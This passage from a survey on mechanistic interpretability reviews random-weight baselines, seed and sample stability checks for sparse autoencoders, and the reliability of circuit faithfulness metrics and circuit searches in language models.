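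Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed greatly. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

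Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, were harder to judge. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised. But the signs of the scores (whether a pixel counted for or against the class) stopped matching the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the bird's shape gets into the map regardless of the weights, and someone who only looked at the map could easily have taken it for a good explanation.

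Later work narrowed the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A photograph of a single object has little else to highlight, so trained and random networks may give similar maps. A method that fails the test is therefore insensitive to the model on the kind of image tested, but not necessarily on other kinds.

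### Control tasks for probes

A control can also randomise the labels instead of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe for parts of speech might learn the task itself, for example by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using the network's representation of the sentence. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words, so they defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as more flexible ones and more selective.

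Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the control task matches the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but would have only one label in the control task, which makes the task unlike natural language and lets a probe do well by memorisation alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Each random label depends on which word it is assigned to, and activations usually contain that information, so they can help a probe predict the labels even though the control assumes they cannot.

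A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their shuffled versions, so they must be using something besides position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the average gain was about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

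Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the network's representations. It can't show whether the network's training mattered, because the network is the same in both conditions. To test that, researchers have to keep the labels and randomise the network's weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the residual stream at several depths of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each trained model they made three random counterparts. The first had Pythia's own weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third combined such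 weights with the trained embeddings. They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred.

They then scored 100 features from each SAE by having a language model describe each feature and use the description to predict where it was active. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. With noise as input, the scores were close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well by several measures. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result from the work behind Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, where description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

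The features of the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, whereas in the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The score measures how accurately a description predicts a feature's activity, so a trivial feature can score as well as an interesting one. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is very easy to describe, and the description will predict its activity almost perfectly.

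### What a random network passes on

One reply to this result is that a random network still preserves structure in its input. Suppose that text has many properties, of which only a few are present at any one position. Let $z$ be the long, mostly zero list of these properties, and let the matrix $D$ pack them into a shorter embedding $x = Dz$. If a layer multiplies this by random weights $W$, the result is

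$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The output is still a sum of a few directions, one for each property present. The directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$, but an SAE can search for them in the same way. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks with such functions seemed to preserve the sparse structure and sometimes strengthen it. The researchers leave open which of these effects explains the results for transformers.

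If this reply is correct, the SAE has correctly found real structure in the activations, and that structure came from the text. The noise experiment supports this interpretation. A trained network running on noise scored near chance, while a random network running on real text scored well, so the scores depended more on the input than on the training. Heap and colleagues cite a contrasting result from earlier work, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input as rare words are.

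The reply shows that SAE features can't be dismissed as noise. But a high average score still doesn't show that the network learned a computation, since text can produce the score without any learning. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. A claim about a particular feature can still hold if random networks have no counterpart to it, which may be true of a late-layer feature that responds to many different words with a related meaning. Claims that some information is available at a layer are also unaffected, because a classifier can still use information that comes straight from the embeddings.

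In the invented French example, a random network would probably also contain a direction that separates French sentences from English ones, because the two languages use different words. Finding the direction would therefore be poor evidence that the trained network had learned to represent French. Removing the direction makes the trained network worse at predicting French, which is better evidence because a random network can't predict French.

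### Putting random numbers into the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. In the "frozen decoder" baseline, the directions keep their random starting values. In the "frozen encoder" baseline, the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, except for the activation thresholds. In the "soft-frozen decoder" baseline, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

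The table shows their results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact about something, such as a city, without changing other facts about it.

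| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, each the best on that measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per condition, the non-significant differences in the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as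 the trained SAEs.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so the decoder can still learn a lot. The encoder was also free to learn, which matters for the description scores (0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one) because they depend on when a feature is active. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. However, when the researchers raised the decoder's minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves a cosine of only about 0.31 for learning, the editing score was still 0.681 and the probing score 0.637. Learned directions therefore seem to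 contribute less to these two scores than one would hope.

Some of the ties between trained and frozen SAEs are due to the measures. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE had an editing score between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or frozen. The score averages how well an edit changed the targeted fact and how well it left the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such measures. Two of the measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism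 of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so the same researchers also built artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, recovered 99.9% of them.

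Real text has a few common features and many rare ones. When the researchers imitated this with artificial features, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is a problem for safety work if the property of interest, such as deception, is rare in the text used to train the SAE. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real ones do not, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that make them up.

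Random baselines have begun to appear in applied work. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on disease histories, compares its SAE with random directions, among other alternatives. The two aren't exactly matched, because the SAE had an average of 18.3 features active at a time and the random baseline had 14.0.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), turn these controls into a general procedure. They propose to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the measured effect of a drug, which needs an error margin and has to do better than a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is that the same score could have come from a network with random weights. To test this, a researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculates it for the trained network.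 The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \geq T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$ networks, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

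Here is an invented example. A probe reads the sentiment of film reviews from one layer with an accuracy of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.50. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on 20 random networks and gets these accuracies:

0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89

Two of the 20 random networks score at least 0.87, so $p = (1 + 2)/21 \approx 0.14$. The probe is 37 points better than guessing but less than 4 points better than the average random network, and the researcher can't rule out that training contributed nothing. If the two highest random scores had been 0.85 and 0.86, $p$ would be $1/21 \approx 0.048$, the lowest value possible with 20 random networks. Getting below 0.01 would require at least 100.

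If a researcher tries twelve layers and reports only the best one, the result has the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study. A fair comparison would then also use the best layer of each random network.

Méloux and colleagues ran three such tests on real models, each with 100 randomised networks. Probes for sentiment on BERT, an older Google language model, beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random baseline only in BERT's middle layers. The third test examined the well-known finding that language models contain a kind of world map, since a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers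 passed the embeddings through layers with random weights, a probe at the last layer still accounted for about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random layers, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. Pythia's layers therefore add to the map, but much of it is already in the embeddings.

These results measure what training added, so a layer that fails the test may still contain the information. How much a pass shows depends on what the researcher randomised. Randomising every weight tests whether learning matters, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the map experiment, tests what the later layers add. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the same model, which would be a more demanding comparison.

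Passing the test doesn't make an explanation the only possible one. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Setting A to 0 in the full network exposes a flaw in the A-only circuit, which fails to predict that the output will still follow the input through B. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and that they report all the explanations if several do equally well.

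Méloux and colleagues argue that random comparisons are needed even when interpretability is judged by its practical usefulness, because a practical benchmark without one can also produce false positives. They make an exception for exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses, not yet to test them.

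## Repeating an analysis with different seeds, samples and settings

A result that beats a random baseline can still depend on the particular run that produced it. Researchers test this by repeating the analysis on the same model with a different seed, sample of text or setting.

### Training the same sparse autoencoder twice

The seed determines the random numbers from which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training. Runs with different seeds can learn different features because the training loss has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference by training two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

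Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this rule. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

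Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

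With more runs, researchers can estimate how often each feature recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing even four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction. The SAEs therefore agreed on most of what they reconstructed. This is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare feature, because rare features are the most likely to change between runs.

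Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability across seeds disappeared, although the features could still get high description scores. In this test, recurrence across seeds distinguished the trained network from the random one, whereas the description scores used by Heap and colleagues had often failed to make that distinction.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

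Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE can learn, and nothing in the model determines the number. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs of different sizes find the same units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means no unit can be broken down into smaller ones.

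One test of completeness added individual features from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction should improve if the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and get worse if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the combined SAE then adds it twice. Some features improved the reconstruction and others made it worse. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE had missed some information.

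To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, so that it rewrote each feature as a sum of a few others. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain why this happens using an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though the six simpler features are more basic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

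**Feature splitting** is one way that features change with the size of an SAE. Suppose a small SAE has a single feature for tokens that start with the letter L. It uses the same direction for "L" and "l", so it cannot reproduce what the model represents about case. A larger SAE can replace it with two features, one for each case. Every token still activates only one of them, so the sparsity penalty need not increase, and the reconstruction error falls because each direction can now include the case. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found such a pair in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). They do not consider splitting much of a problem, because both features are easy to identify and together still track the letter L.

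**Feature absorption** is more troublesome. It occurs when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". Suppose that both have length one and are at right angles, and that the activation on "short" is $s + t$. The two possible dictionaries work as follows:

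1. In the dictionary a person would choose, one feature has direction $s$ and the other has direction $t$. Both are active on "short" with a coefficient of 1, so the coefficients add up to 2.
2. In the other dictionary, the second feature has direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. It reproduces "short" on its own with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, provided that the first feature stays inactive on that word.

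Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Training therefore produces a feature that seems to detect words starting with S but is inactive on "short".

Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma. Ablating the feature for "short" affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along a probe for "starts with S". They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

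Someone who reads only the passages on which a feature is most active will not notice the cases where it should be active but isn't. For example, a feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on one particular kind of deception. Retraining with another seed might not expose the problem either, because the loss rewards this kind of gap in every run.

### Measuring and raising consistency

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) responded to this kind of pessimism. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency and can raise it by choosing the right design. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs:

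$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $a_i$ is a direction in the first dictionary, $b_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner in the second, and $\pi$ is the pairing that gives the highest average. A value of 1 means the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order and sign.

They trained several SAE designs on Pythia-160M and kept the most consistent settings for each. TopK reached a consistency score of 0.80. Paired features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the paired features' descriptions were from 1 to 10, the pairs with the highest cosines averaged 8.28 and those with the lowest averaged 1.71.

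The 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features above a threshold, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The experiments also used different parts of the model, dictionary sizes and amounts of text. Within the 0.80 average, the 33 most frequently active features had a mean similarity of 0.96 to their partners, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

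The studies disagree about which SAE design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard design with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues also found the standard design more stable, with fewer than 1% of its features unstable, compared with about 10% for TopK with 64 active features. But the standard SAEs explained only 83–86% of the variance, while TopK explained 89%, so some of the extra stability came with worse reconstruction.

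Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ directions from some dictionary, no two such sums give the same activation, and the data contain enough different combinations. Then all dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly have the same directions, up to order and scale. On artificial data built to fit these assumptions, TopK SAEs nearly recovered the true dictionary, with a similarity of 0.97. SAEs for real language models, however, do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows how many features they should have.

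Another of the paper's experiments used artificial data with 80 true features and an SAE with room for 160. The learned features had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 between runs. With spare capacity, several learned directions can match a true feature about equally well, and each run may arrive at different ones. Low consistency therefore does not always mean that an SAE has missed the true features.

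The number of active features per token can also affect how many features recur across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds each. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features in one SAE recurred under both other seeds. With 128 the share was 56%, and with 256 it was 3%. Most features in the 256 setting were almost never active, but even among those in regular use, only about 16% were stable.

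Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would recur. A classifier using six simple statistics scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Activation frequency alone scored 0.61. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction was to those of its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable.

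SAEs need much less training data to reconstruct activations well than to learn consistent features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, 5 million tokens were enough to get close to the reconstruction quality of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the features matched by a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Researchers who stopped training as soon as reconstruction was good would therefore stop long before the features were consistent. Barez and colleagues recommend describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

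### How one circuit can get several scores

For circuits, even the measure of success depends on the researcher's choices. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. A common definition of faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{ablated score}}{\text{full-model score} - \text{ablated score}}$$

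The score might be the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. The ablated score is the score after researchers ablate the whole network, including the circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full model. Values can fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

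Here is an invented example. A model completes "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to" with Mary, and its logit for Mary is 4.0 higher than its logit for John. A researcher has found a circuit for this task and tests it in three ways:

| What replaces the ablated activations | Circuit score | Ablated score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| Their average over prompts with many different names | 4.6 | 0 | 115% |
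| Their values on the same sentence with Mary handing over the milk | 2.0 | −4.0 | 75% |

The circuit is the same in all three rows. Zero ablation removes everything the rest of the network contributes, including information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then receives inputs unlike any it normally gets. Mean ablation keeps the common information and removes what varies from prompt to prompt. The result can exceed 100% if the removed parts normally weaken the preference for the right name. Resample ablation uses values from another prompt. In this example, that prompt's answer is John, so the rest of the network pushes the output towards the wrong name.

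Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this was a real problem for the best-known circuit at the time, the one that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. (They divided the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting an ablated score, which in the last row of the table would give 50% and not 75%.)

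Miller and colleagues ablated connections as well as whole heads, used both mean and resample ablation, and compared ablating at every token position with ablating only at the positions the circuit specified. The results ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on these choices. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed had a median well above 100%.

The averaging method also affected the results. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher values than dividing one average by another. A few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally and the denominator is close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average and still behave quite differently from the model on many individual prompts.

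Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the question a researcher is asking, and they do not conclude that one kind is correct. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one who takes this as given and wants to know how the model chooses between names. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they knew, in which one connection carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

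The direction of patching can also change which components an analysis identifies. Suppose an output requires two components to be active together. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so patching in this direction identifies both. Restoring only one in a corrupted run does not recover the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that restoring components one at a time in such a circuit identifies only the output.

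More recent tools have not removed the problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit discovery, reports twelve circuits in models from several families. All twelve scored at least 0.91 when judged by patching, but when the researchers set everything outside the circuits to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

### Searching for the same circuit again

Miller and colleagues mostly rescored circuits that others had already found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), one of the fast gradient-based methods. It estimates the effect of patching a connection by multiplying the change in activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt by the average gradient of the score at several points between the two.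 Researchers combine these estimates over many prompts and build the circuit from the connections with the largest effects.

Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others dropped out. They then ran the complete circuit search on each dataset. They did this for three standard tasks on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

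The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Oddly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. This may be because the averages cover different tasks, since the researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three.

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared only three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains only part of this, because the index would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better by this measure.

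Some of the other circuits in the study were poor. On the task with two names, the circuits in the same Llama model had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on 69–82% of the prompts. If a method fails to find a good circuit, it is not surprising that each run finds a different one. The results are strong evidence against trusting a single run of these methods with their usual settings, but weaker evidence that good circuits are unstable.

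The study also separates real variation between prompts from variation added by approximation. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers calculated each connection's exact effect on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection's importance does differ from prompt to prompt. With the simpler approximation EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues suggest running at least 100 resamples and treating an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

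The results of other searches depend on incidental details. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visits the heads within a layer is changed, and that EAP does so when only the names in the prompts are changed.

But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits in GPT-2 Small varied less than random ones, even when it changed the ablation, the measure, the prompts and other choices at once. Circuits of a fixed size scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. In the twelve cases in *CircuitKIT*, the average overlap between runs with three different seeds was between 0.80 and 0.92.

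Better methods can also reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares EAP-IG with a new method, CEAP, on separate samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits were more stable than EAP-IG's and about as faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image classifiers, repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the data and keeps only components that appear often enough. Its circuits were very similar across 40 seeds, partly because the method leaves out the borderline components that would otherwise change between runs.

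### Noise or equally good descriptions

Instability has at least two possible explanations. The method may be noisy, so that more data or a better estimate would lead to one answer, or several descriptions may be equally good, as in the small networks where researchers could list many perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out that their results fit the second explanation but do not prove it, since small samples and approximations would also make circuits vary.

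To distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the search on several separate samples of prompts, then on several larger samples, increasing the size each time and using exact patching instead of approximations where they have enough compute. They would test all the circuits on one large set of new prompts with the same ablation. If the differences are noise, the circuits should become more alike as the samples grow. If several descriptions are equally good, the overlap should level off below 1 while the circuits still score equally well. If the overlap levels off and some circuits score worse, the search is probably getting stuck on poor solutions. The same design works for SAEs, with more training text in place of more prompts.

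Parts of this experiment have already been done. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, the overlap between circuits rose steadily with the number of images, which suggests that the differences between them came from noise. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for SAEs on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, so more data alone is unlikely to remove them.

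They also found that many of the unstable features in GPT-2 rarely recurred individually, but the space these features spanned in one run closely approximated the space they spanned in another. A plane is a simpler example, with far fewer dimensions. Any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can be combined to reach every point in it, so two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions.

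Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether lying in a shared plane could make features unstable, using artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the runs. For features like these, a claim about the shared space is safer than one about any single direction. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

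Differences in the mixture of prompts between samples can also look like noise in the results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. If each sample contains a different mixture of templates, the combined circuit will change even if the search makes no mistakes. Running a separate search for each template would show whether this is the cause.

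How much instability matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of SAE features. In Gemma-2-2B, two different samples of sycophancy examples (telling users what they want to hear) produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the steering vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 and changed the model's behaviour by almost the same amount. Averaging over many features makes the vector insensitive to which connections are in the circuit. Two samples are very few, but the result suggests that a steering vector can be reliable even when a claim about a particular connection is not. Unstable circuits may not always be versions of one mechanism, however. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the agreement between circuits on a measure of what they do was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

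## Applying a finding to new inputs in the same model

Even if a circuit or feature reappears in every run, all the runs may have used the same kind of text. People who rely on a finding will mostly apply it to text that nobody has analysed, so researchers have also tested whether findings hold for new inputs in the same model.

### Two early results

Researchers often label a neuron or an SAE feature by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer was most active on questions about the meaning of a song. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences were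 about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random and which contained top sentences, meaning those that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the collection the sentences came from, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Results for random directions were similar to those for neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets.

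This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four collections occupy different regions of its activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction are often close to each other, so they have something in common, but what they share can differ from one collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence both of directions that have a meaning only within one dataset and of global directions, along which a concept becomes more common across datasets.

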